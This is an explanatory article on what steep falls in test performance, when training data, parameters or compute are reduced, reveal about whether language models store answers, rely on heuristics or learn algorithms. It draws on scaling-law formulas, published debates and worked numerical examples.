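# What capability collapse under reduced training data or compute shows about internal structure in neural networks

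## What is reduced, what is lost, and what a network may contain

Capability collapse is a steep fall in a neural network's test performance when its developers train it with less data, fewer parameters or less computation. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple connected units and learns its behaviour from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. Among language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a small model trained on a modest amount of text often does no better than guessing on mathematics or programming problems that a larger one solves. Some observers conclude that the larger model must have memorised its answers. Judging that conclusion requires distinguishing between the several reductions that "less training" can mean, and between memorised answers and the other things a network can contain.

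Two unrelated phenomena are also called collapse. "Model collapse", which *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviews at length, is the decay of models trained on text that other models generated. "Collapse" can also mean a sharp drop in a finished model's accuracy on longer or harder versions of a problem, without any reduction in its training.

### Training a language model

Deep learning algorithms adjust the strengths of the connections between a network's units whenever the network makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). These strengths are the network's parameters, or weights. Most of the computation usually goes into pre-training, in which the network is trained on an enormous body of text. Later stages, together called post-training, refine the network for particular uses.

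The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are a convenient example because their developers published the training text and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Before training, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, numerals or punctuation marks. The 7-billion-parameter model made a single pass through 5.93 trillion tokens in pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts that at 23.7 terabytes, counting four bytes per token.

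At each position in the text the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program looks up the token that did come next, computes a penalty, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, each such step covers about 4 million tokens, so the whole pass takes roughly a million and a half steps. The penalty for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave it: 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred. The average penalty is the loss,

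L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(correct token at position t, given the tokens before it),

where T is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. Lower is better.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The usual estimate, which *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) sets out, is six operations per parameter per token:

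C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed, which equals tokens per step times steps. For the smaller Olmo 3 this gives about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. D counts a token again every time the network meets it, so it can far exceed the amount of text. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), for instance, the text corpus holds 100 million words while training runs to a billion, or about ten passes.

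A network might reach a low loss on its training text by storing that text, so developers keep some examples out of training and measure loss or accuracy on those. Generalisation is success on these held-out examples. Memorisation is success on an example that depends on that example having been in the training data. A network is overfitting when it keeps improving on its training text while its held-out loss rises. Held-out tests are less reliable for language models because their training text is so large that it can include test questions without anyone noticing. Gan and colleagues count this contamination among the open problems of the field.

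### Five reductions

"Less compute" is an incomplete description of a training run, because very different runs can have the same product of parameters and tokens, N × D. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists the training compute of a dozen open models, and two of them used the same amount, 1.9 × 10²³ operations. SmolLM3-3B has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, while LFM-2.5-1.2B has 1.17 billion parameters and was trained on 28 trillion. This also makes it impossible to vary parameters alone, since an experimenter who halves them must either halve the compute or double the tokens.

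| Intervention | What the experimenter cuts | What a clean comparison holds fixed | What tends to change along with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer examples | Distinct training tokens | Parameters and training steps | Number of passes over each example |
| Narrower range of examples | Variety of tasks, topics or sentence patterns | Parameters, steps and number of examples | How often each remaining kind recurs |
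| Smaller network | Parameters, before training | Training text and tokens processed | Training compute |
| Shorter training | Training steps | Parameters and the text available | Distinct tokens seen, in a single-pass run |
| Cutting down after training | Parameters of the finished network | The entire training run | Values of the remaining parameters, with some methods |

In an ordinary single-pass run, less text also means fewer training steps, so the effect of having fewer examples is hard to isolate. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) fixes the text at 200 million tokens and places no limit on compute. With standard settings, repeating the text helped a 300-million-parameter model up to a point, after which held-out loss rose. Using larger networks did not solve the problem, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.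 The researchers then strengthened weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero, to as much as thirty times its usual value. Held-out loss now fell steadily as the network grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 31 for the correct token. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks lowered the limit further. The researchers estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best combination of methods, which is therefore more sample-efficient, meaning that it needs less data to reach a given performance.

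*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result with 100 million tokens. Earlier recipes could make loss worse as compute grew, while the paper's recipe improved it throughout. So a poor score after training on little text reflects the training method as well as the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that extra passes over the same text help, but with diminishing returns, so repetition does not fully replace new text.

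The variety of training data is separate from its quantity. A million sums that all have 7 as their second number make a large but narrow training set. The experiments in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) use transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. They vary the number of distinct tasks from which the training sequences come, and measure the network's behaviour after 100,000 steps. With few tasks, the network's predictions resemble those of a predictor that has memorised the training tasks; with many, they resemble those of a predictor that generalises to new ones. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), where small transformers learn made-up facts embedded in sentence templates, more diverse data improves performance only when training goes on long enough. A network trained briefly on varied text can therefore perform worse than it would have after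 more training, and if an experiment reduces variety and training length together, researchers cannot tell which change caused a decline.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that a smaller network would catch up with a larger one if it trained for longer. They trained networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 simple regression tasks, some common and some rare, each of which the networks could learn. They prove that in this setting a network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility, which is the frequency of the task multiplied by the feature's weight within it. For example, a feature with weight 0.5 in a task that makes up 2% of the data has a utility of 0.01, so it ranks below a feature with weight 0.02 in a task that makes up 60%, which has a utility of 0.012. If the network has room for only one of them,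 it keeps the second. Consistent with this, narrow networks did badly on rare tasks, and training them up to ten times longer did not help. The theorem covers only this simplified setting, but the researchers also trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with new tasks mixed in, and again only the larger ones learned the rare and complex tasks.

Published models rarely differ in only one respect. The Olmo 3 base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters score 60.4 and 75.3 on the trivia benchmark Jeopardy, and 75.5 and 80.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ettinger and colleagues trained the larger model on somewhat less pre-training text (5.5 trillion tokens), but with about four times the compute, larger batches and a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Size is probably the main cause of the gap, though these scores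 alone cannot establish that.

To study shorter training, researchers usually use checkpoints, copies of the network that developers save during training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses ten from a single run of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, ranging from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens. The architecture and source of text stay the same throughout, but the run passes over the data only once, so early checkpoints have trained on fewer examples as well as for fewer steps. An early checkpoint also differs from a run planned to stop at that point, because developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training.

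Pruning removes weights from a network that has already been trained, so it doesn't change the training. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) removed growing shares of the weights from six models, the largest with 33 billion parameters, without retraining them. Recall of facts from pre-training became noticeably worse once more than about 30% of the weights were removed. In-context learning, the use of information or examples in the prompt without any change to the parameters, largely survived the removal of 60 to 70%. The paper reports the same contrast between separately trained models of different sizes. However, in one of the model families, LLaMA, the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 1 trillion tokens and the 33-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion, so data and size vary together.

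A pruned network may have the same number of working parameters as a smaller network trained from scratch, but it had more parameters available while it was learning. If it still performs a task after pruning, its remaining weights are enough for that task. This does not show that training would have found such a solution in a network that started at that size, and the results of Huang and colleagues suggest that often it would not.

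### Tables, heuristics and algorithms

Addition shows what might lie behind a correct answer. Take 226 + 68 = 294.

A lookup table stores question-and-answer pairs. To cover every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 999, it needs a million entries, or about half as many if it ignores the order of the numbers. The entry for 226 + 68 doesn't help with 227 + 68.

Heuristics are learned rules that work on a limited range of inputs, and several weak ones can together determine an exact answer. For 226 + 68, one rule might place the sum of a number in the 220s and a number in the 60s between 280 and 300. Another might give a final digit of 4 when the two numbers end in 6 and 8, which leaves 284 and 294. A rule about remainders on division by 3 would then rule out 284, since 226 leaves 1 and 68 leaves 2, so the sum must be divisible by 3. None of these rules adds the two numbers, but the set as a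 whole will answer many sums that were never in the training data. It will fail wherever its rules leave a gap or conflict.

A general algorithm is a procedure that gives the correct answer for every input in a stated class. Column addition is an example. To add 226 and 68, we add 6 and 8 to get 14, write 4 and carry 1, then add 2, 6 and 1 to get 9, and bring down the 2 to get 294. The same steps work for numbers of any length, as long as there is room to write them down.

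Testing a network on sums held out of its training data quickly exposes a lookup table. This test is much less useful for telling heuristics from an algorithm, because both can succeed on new examples, and a large set of heuristics may make few errors on numbers of ordinary size. To tell them apart, researchers can test inputs on which the two should differ, or examine the network's internal computation. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internal computation of four language models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. For the prompt 226 − 68 they found, among others, a unit that responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. They conclude that the models do arithmetic mainly with a "bag of heuristics".

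The three kinds of content can coexist. A language model might recall 25 + 25 because it appears often in the training text, work out 226 + 68 by heuristics, and carry out column addition digit by digit when a user asks for written working. Arbitrary facts, such as the year of a battle, have to be stored in some form, so any model that knows history and can also add will be a mixture. Small networks provide direct evidence of mixtures. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts an experiment by Nanda and colleagues in which a small transformer learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network first memorised answers, then formed a circuit (a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation) for a general algorithm, and only afterwards lost what it had memorised. Memorisation can also be partial. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context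 learning in transformers* (2026), a network whose training sequences came from more than about 256 sources could memorise only some of those sources.

An algorithm is general only over some class of inputs, so a claim that a model has, or lacks, a general algorithm for addition is incomplete without saying which additions are meant. In clock arithmetic the class is finite, and a network can get every member of it right without being able to add ordinary numbers. Nikankin and colleagues studied sums in which each number, including the answer, was a single token, which in one of their models meant numbers up to 1,000. They did not test for an algorithm that handles longer numbers. Written form also matters, since a procedure that works on "226 + 68" may not work on "two hundred and twenty-six plus sixty-eight". Every language model also has a limit on how much text it can process at once (about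 65,000 tokens for Olmo 3), so none is general over numbers of unlimited length.

Suppose a large language model adds three-digit numbers reliably, and a model with far less training gets nearly all of them wrong. Can we tell from the weaker model's failure whether the stronger one uses a table, heuristics or an algorithm, and does it matter which of the five reductions caused the failure?

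## The argument from collapse to memorisation

Those who take the weaker model's failure as proof of memorisation usually argue that the stronger model became good at the problems only after a vast amount of training. Learning a general method, they say, would have taken far less, so the model must be using stored answers.

Most writers who have examined why language models need so much data do not conclude that the models only memorise. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* distinguishes the strong claim that language models memorise exclusively from the more believable claim that they memorise excessively, with a little in-context learning added. Under the second claim, no particular task is impossible in principle, but the models use too many parameters and too much data and computation for each task. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Dwarkesh Patel and François Chollet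 are all closer to the second claim than to the first, though they disagree about what the data provides.

### What the sceptics claim

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen starts from the premise that a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, few of which anyone has found. He sees little evidence that current systems contain these ideas. The systems are far from sample-efficient and do badly on truly novel tasks, and a person with the same knowledge could do much that they cannot. He thinks that when a model does something impressive, we should partly conclude that the task required less general intelligence than we thought.

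Benson-Tilsen anticipates two replies. One is that a sufficiently large network has room for a circuit that implements the missing algorithms. He answers that what matters is what training can reach, which may be much less than the best circuit of a given size. The other reply is that the algorithms are implicit in the training text. He doubts this because people seldom write down how they think. A published proof leaves out the false starts and the ideas the mathematician dropped after a few seconds, so training on proofs exposes a model to the results of discovery but very little of the process.

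Benson-Tilsen also expects that in the next few years no language model trained on 300 times less data will match the models of 2025, though he later thought that 1,000 or 3,000 times might express his view better. So he expects capability collapse, and he treats it as a symptom of a learning process that lacks important ideas. He accepts that the finished models have a small amount of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems rather than apply existing knowledge, and he does not call them lookup tables. He says that further training gives them more "partial concepts", mostly ones that were already in the data.

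In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that developers have made models better mainly by widening and improving their data, and that it is unclear whether they have made training much more sample-efficient. He sees even reinforcement learning as largely a way of making data. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker picks out the correct attempts, and training makes those more likely. This works only if the model already has some chance of succeeding, so developers also pay hundreds of human experts to demonstrate each skill. Patel also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. A rival can collect training data from a public model's answers but cannot copy its developer's training methods that way, so he infers that data matters more. This inference is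 suggestive at best, since methods also spread through publications and staff who change employers.

None of this shows what form the learned skills take. A network that contained an exact algorithm for each of a thousand narrow tasks, and had needed many separate examples to learn each one, would fit Patel's description as well as a network full of lookup tables would.

In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet calls a language model an interpolative database whose entries include millions of small text-processing programs. In his account, a prompt works as an address in this database. If a user asks how to sort a list in Python and wants the answer in the style of a pirate, the model retrieves what it has stored about sorting, then retrieves a program for changing style and runs it on the result. Because the database is continuous, a slightly different prompt reaches a nearby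 entry and produces a slightly different answer.

A stored program of this kind is more than a lookup table, since the pirate program works on sentences that no one has written before. Chollet objects that the programs are unreliable and that a model cannot build new ones when it needs them. For example, a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums adds very accurately but still makes occasional mistakes, which he attributes to interpolating between examples instead of following the exact procedure. This is close to the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found. He grants that networks learn abstractions from training, but says they need many orders of magnitude more data than people do. He also writes that o3, a model OpenAI previewed in 2024 that does extensive computation before answering, showed signs of genuine fluid intelligence. The book's figures for how badly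 language models do on unfamiliar puzzles are now out of date, but his account of what the models store does not depend on those figures.

### Training as a search for programs

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman (2026) proposes that deep learning works because training searches for simple programs, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. This is nearly the reverse of the memorisation argument. He compares deep learning with Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, but Furman suggests that gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step, reaches similar results in a way that nobody yet understands.

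Furman's evidence comes from looking inside networks. In an image classifier called InceptionV1, researchers traced the connections into a unit that responds to dogs' heads and found that it combines the outputs of units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The same edge detectors help to recognise wheels, faces and buildings. A table of labelled pictures would have no such shared parts. His other main case is a small network that learns clock arithmetic. These cases show that networks can learn solutions made of parts, but he says they do not establish that this always happens or that training consistently favours simplicity.

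The term "program synthesis" can hide a disagreement. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) argue that deep learning is not enough by itself and that engineers must add a search for programs. Furman thinks deep learning already is such a search. Both sides think that trained networks contain programs of some kind, but they disagree about how widely those programs apply and whether a network can combine them to deal with something new.

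Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) found evidence that favours the sceptics on the second of these points. They trained LLaMA models on tasks that combine several simpler ones, and the models needed more examples to learn a combination than to relearn all the simpler tasks from scratch. If the networks had stored the simpler tasks as parts that training could easily reuse, they should have needed few examples to learn the combination. But this result concerns how much training the combination takes, and a network that eventually learns it may still have a sound procedure for it.

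### Size and training method

Demski accepts most of what Benson-Tilsen says about current models, including their need for data and their weakness on novel problems, but doubts that the causes are fundamental. He used to make almost the same argument as the one discussed here. He thought that transformers could not represent concepts as people do, and so had to memorise many cases where a person could use one generalisation. If so, no transformer should have been able to reach the competence of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by training on about as much text as a person encounters. Demski gave up this view when entrants in the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on that much text, reached that level with small changes to the architecture and more passes over the text.

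Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is far weaker than the models whose need for data they were discussing. Demski replied that the budgets were small, and thought it plausible that a larger effort would reach the level of GPT-4 or beyond. The GPT-2 result counts against his old claim that the architecture makes such learning impossible, but it does not show how much data the abilities of later models require.

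Demski's other suggestion is that current models may simply be too small, since larger networks generally learn more from the same data. Patel gives a calculation against this. It uses the "Chinchilla" scaling law, a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 to predict loss from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E, A, B, α and β are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When developers split a fixed amount of compute optimally between N and D, the parameter term A/N^α equals β/α, or 0.82, times the data term B/D^β. An infinitely large network would remove the parameter term. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its original value before the loss returned to its starting level, which means the data could be cut by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten. He estimates that the difference between people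 and models is a factor of thousands to millions, so if the formula is right, size alone cannot account for it.

That condition is very uncertain, because an infinite network is far outside the range of sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. The calculation also assumes their training method, and Kim and colleagues saved a factor of about five by changing the method. Patel's argument is therefore much stronger against the suggestion that size is the whole explanation than against Demski's suggestion that developers could train differently.

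### The learner and what it has learned

Patel and Demski are arguing about how much data a learning process needs. The main objection to the argument from collapse is that this is a separate question from whether the finished network contains a table or an algorithm. A computer that writes programs at random and keeps the first one that correctly answers a thousand sample sums might run for centuries, but the program it keeps could be column addition. A machine that copies down every sum it is shown, with its answer, needs to see each example only once, but it will only ever contain a table.

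Sample efficiency also depends on what a learner starts with. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) points out that the same architecture can look extremely inefficient when it starts from random parameters and quite efficient after training, when it may pick up a new notation from a single example in the prompt. People depend on prior knowledge too. The post describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise what they were for. Players took under two minutes to finish the original game but over twenty to finish the disguised one, which they explored almost at random. Those who finished the original quickly were relying on what they already knew about things like ladders, keys and gravity, so it would be odd to conclude that they had memorised its moves.

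Training data can supply such a head start without supplying any answers. In another experiment described in the post, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on sequences from cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a local rule. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so the network had to infer the rule from earlier tokens to predict later ones. After about 160 million of these tokens, the network learned ordinary text, mathematics or code about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from scratch. It also did better than a network that had begun with ten times as many tokens of web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention weights, which control how the network uses earlier tokens. The automata contained no words or facts, so whatever the network carried over from them was not a store of answers. The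 speedup is modest compared with the factors that Benson-Tilsen and Patel have in mind, but it shows that an ability can come from training data that doesn't contain the answers.

Sceptics reasonably reply that a model that can learn from its prompt is itself a learner, and that one might expect an efficient training process, but not an inefficient one, to produce general machinery for learning. If a network had acquired such machinery during pre-training, it should need little data to learn each new skill. According to Patel, developers still need enormous amounts of data to add a skill to a model already trained on much of the internet, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. Benson-Tilsen similarly expects that further training of the current kind would not lead a model to form new concepts quickly. Steven Byrnes, who studies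 the brain with a view to AI safety, objects in the comments on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* that a head start does not fully explain the gap, because nobody can give an existing general-purpose learning algorithm the equivalent of eighteen years of varied experience and then teach it to drive in thirty hours.

This should lower our confidence that today's networks contain powerful general machinery for learning. I would not lower it very far on Patel's evidence alone, because adding a skill by gradient descent only indirectly tests what a network can learn from its prompt, and developers also buy data to make a skill reliable after the model has roughly acquired it. The rejoinder is much weaker against the claim that networks contain narrower algorithms, because a network could be very poor at acquiring new skills and still contain an exact procedure for adding numbers.

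### A table for clock arithmetic

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. To add 100 and 50, we subtract 113 from 150, which leaves 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers to add, few enough to work out exactly what a pure lookup table would score.

Suppose an experimenter trains one network on a random 40% of the pairs, and it gets all of the other 7,661 right. A second network, trained on only 10%, gets 1% of its held-out pairs right. (These results are made up, though small networks trained on this task do move from chance to nearly perfect scores.) According to the argument from collapse, this drop means the first network must have been a lookup table.

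But a table has no entry for any held-out pair, so its answers there are no better than guesses. One guess in 113 will be right, which gives a score of 0.9% whether the experimenter filled the table with 10% of the pairs or 90%. The second network's score is what we would expect of a table. The first network's score rules out a table, and accuracy on held-out pairs can collapse only because that network had something more, whether heuristics or a general algorithm.

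A table that ignores the order of the numbers would do somewhat better. If it contains 100 + 50, it can also answer 50 + 100, so a table with 40% of the pairs would get about 40% of the held-out ones right, and a table with 10% would get about 11%. This is a small generalisation, still far from 100%. An experimenter can remove this advantage by putting both orders of each pair in the training set or both in the held-out set.

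The picture changes if the experimenter draws test questions from all 12,769 pairs, including those used in training. When a share c of the questions also occurs in the training set, a pure table scores

c + (1 − c)/113.

| Share of pairs in training | Table's score on held-out pairs | Table's score on questions drawn from all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% | 90.1% |
| 40% | 0.9% | 40.5% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 10.8% |

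Now the table's score falls almost in proportion to coverage. Cutting the training set from 90% to 10% of the pairs makes the score collapse, but the table loses no understanding because it never had any. Tests of language models often lie between the two cases because of contamination, and the tester seldom knows c, which is likely to be higher for a larger training corpus. What a collapse shows about a language model therefore depends heavily on whether the test questions were truly held out.

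Cutting parameters instead of examples leaves coverage unchanged, but collapse is still ambiguous, for a different reason. A smaller network may lack room for all the entries of a table or for all the parts of an algorithm. It may also have room for a solution that training never reaches because more common tasks take up the capacity, as Huang and colleagues found for rare and complex tasks.

### How much a collapse should change the odds

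Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that the evidence is more probable under the first. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose a large model does well on a benchmark. For simplicity, assume it relies either on stored answers or on a general algorithm, and that the two are equally likely at the start. Its developers then train a second model on a tenth of the data. The second model has a 95% chance of collapsing if the first relies on stored answers, and an 85% chance if the first relies on an algorithm, because a tenth of the data will usually be too little for training to find the algorithm.

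The second model collapses. This raises the probability that the first relies on stored answers from 50% to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.85), or 53%, even though the result looked decisive. If the second model had kept its abilities, the probability would have fallen to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15), or 25%, so on these numbers the absence of a collapse would have been much more informative than its presence.

By comparison, if the model being tested does well on new questions that the developers have verifiably kept out of training, the probability that it relies on stored answers falls from 53% to about 2.4%. This assumes that a model relying on stored answers has a 2% probability of doing well, that a model with an algorithm has a 90% probability, and that the two pieces of evidence are independent given either hypothesis.

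The conclusion depends mostly on the 85% figure. Someone who thinks a general algorithm, once within reach, should be learnable from few examples might put it at 30%, and then a collapse would raise the probability of stored answers to 76%. The dispute is therefore about how much data gradient descent needs to find a general solution when one exists, and it can need a great deal. A standard example is parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s in certain positions. A one-line program can do this, yet networks trained by gradient descent can fail to find the solution even after seeing very many examples. Thomm and colleagues' result on combined tasks also suggests that gradient descent can need a lot of data. So does the sceptics' own case, which creates a difficulty for the argument from collapse, because the worse gradient descent is as a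 learner, the more we should expect a collapse even when the larger model has learned an algorithm.

### What each structure predicts

We can learn more from a collapse by looking at which questions the model can no longer answer and how its errors increase as training data or compute is reduced. We would expect different patterns from lookup tables, heuristics and general algorithms.

| Test or reduction | Lookup table | Heuristics | General algorithm |
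|---|---|---|---|
| New questions of a familiar kind | Chance | Well above chance, sometimes nearly perfect | Correct throughout the stated class |
| Fewer training examples, tested on questions that overlap with them | Falls in proportion to coverage | Falls gradually as rules become cruder or go missing | Little change until training no longer finds the algorithm, then a steep fall |
| A whole range of inputs left out of training | Chance throughout that range | Errors that increase with distance from the familiar range | Still correct, if the remaining examples suffice to teach it and the range is within its class |
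| Smaller network, same training text | Loses entries, probably the rarest first | Loses rules, so more questions fall into gaps | Survives down to some minimum size |
| Pattern of errors | Depends on whether the exact question occurred in training | Clusters where rules leave gaps or conflict, often with answers that are nearly right | Depends on the number of steps more than on how common the question is |

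The entries for general algorithms need the most care because they apply only to a network that has learned one. If reduced data or compute prevents training from finding the algorithm, the network may learn a lookup table or heuristics instead and behave accordingly. Chollet's stored programs could belong in either of the last two columns, depending on how wide a class of inputs each one handles.

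A fall in score is even harder to interpret when a model uses a mixture of methods. A large model might score 96 on a benchmark of 100 questions by answering 40 from stored text, getting 36 of another 40 right by heuristics, and solving the last 20 with an algorithm. A second model, trained on a tenth of the data, might score 24 because its training data included only 4 of the first 40 questions, its cruder heuristics get 20 of the next 40 right, and it never learned the algorithm. The two total scores aren't enough to work out these separate contributions. To separate them, a tester has to sort the questions by whether they occurred in training, how much they differ from familiar inputs, and how many steps they take.

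## Smooth loss and sudden drops in scaling studies

When developers cut a model's training data or parameters, its benchmark scores can drop sharply while its loss rises slowly and predictably. How sharp a collapse looks therefore depends on what researchers measure. The main evidence on how loss relates to scores comes from scaling studies, in which researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text.

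### A formula for loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The formula they fitted to the results is the one behind Patel's calculation:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, most of them used only once. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because most sentences can continue in more than one way. The parameter term, A/N^α, is the extra loss that a network of limited size would have even after perfect training. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. A and B scale these two terms, and α and β determine how fast they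 shrink as N and D grow. For example, multiplying the number of parameters by ten divides the parameter term by 10^α. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Hoffmann's team also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With a tenth of the text, the data term grows by a factor of 10^0.28, or 1.9, and the loss becomes

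L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.311 ≈ 2.08.

The typical probability of the correct token falls from about 1 in 6.9 to about 1 in 8. If the developers cut the parameters tenfold instead, the loss rises to 2.04. Each term in the formula is a smooth curve, so the predicted loss never jumps.

### How far parameters can replace data

Patel's estimate of how much data unlimited parameters would save depends on the ratio between the parameter term and the data term when developers split their compute optimally. To find that ratio, suppose they have a fixed amount of compute and make the network 1% larger. They must then train it on about 1% fewer tokens. The parameter term shrinks by about α% of its value and the data term grows by about β% of its value. At the best split these two changes cancel, so

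α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β,

which makes the parameter term β/α times as large as the data term. As in Patel's calculation, removing the parameter term altogether would then cut the text needed by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β),

or 8.5 with the published constants. A network ten times larger, which is at least possible to build, would save a factor of 3.7.

Swapping α and β in the expression shows that extra data can replace parameters only up to a factor of about 10.4. A network with less than roughly a tenth of the parameters of a compute-optimal model would therefore never reach that model's loss, however much text it was trained on. Huang and colleagues make a similar argument for their claim that small networks miss part of the data even with unlimited training. However, the exponents they give for Chinchilla, 0.46 and 0.51, do not match the ones above. These were probably meant for another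 purpose, since Hoffmann's team used similar numbers to describe how fast the best model size and the best amount of data grow with compute. The argument by Huang's team requires α to be larger than 0.34, the exponent they give for compute-optimal training, but the published α is also 0.34. Their conclusion still holds, because the parameter term sets a minimum loss for each size of network.

The constants are uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original data points from the positions and colours in a published chart, and found that the printed constants fit them poorly. This was partly because the constants had been rounded (β was 0.2849 before rounding) and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The table applies the published formula and two re-fits to a model with Chinchilla's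 70 billion parameters.

| Source of the constants | α | β | Loss with 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss with 140 billion tokens | Data saved by unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 2.08 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, without five unusual runs | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.97 | 2.07 | 7.1 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with those runs | 0.345 | 0.452 | 2.01 | 2.09 | 6.4 times |

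The main re-fit, in the second row, is also more consistent with how Chinchilla was trained. It implies a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the original constants imply about 70. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) again puts α at about 0.35 but β at 0.44 to 0.46, so the fits differ more on the data exponent, β, than on α. In all these fits, a tenfold cut in data raises the loss by roughly 0.1, and no increase in model size would make up for a hundredfold cut.

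The five unusual runs matter for capability collapse because they had the least data for their size, under 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some models in that part of the chart had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute, and Besiroglu's team could not tell why. Cutting Chinchilla's data a hundredfold would leave it with 0.2 tokens per parameter, where the smooth formula may no longer apply. The formula also doesn't cover repeated passes over a small amount of text, which Kim and colleagues found could raise the loss unless they changed the training method.

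### Why scores can fall faster than loss

Hoffmann's team compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model that used the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Their formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, just 0.06 above Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher's score.

The gap can be much wider when a test gives no credit for partly correct answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. A weaker model with a probability of 0.80 per token scores 0.80¹⁰, or 11%. The average penalty per token rises by only 0.17, from 0.05 to 0.22, which is about what the original formula predicts for a tenfold cut in data. For answers of thirty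 tokens, the scores would be 21% and 0.1%. The score collapses in this example even though the weaker model may be using the same method as the stronger one and making more mistakes.

Loss can also hide a real collapse, because it is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model loses its ability to add, so the probability it gives to the correct answer falls from nearly 1 to 0.1. The loss on those tokens rises by 2.3, but the average loss rises by only 0.00023, which is too little for a developer watching it to notice.

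### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a test of short sums and multiplications, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did not show a similar jump until 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. The paper argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

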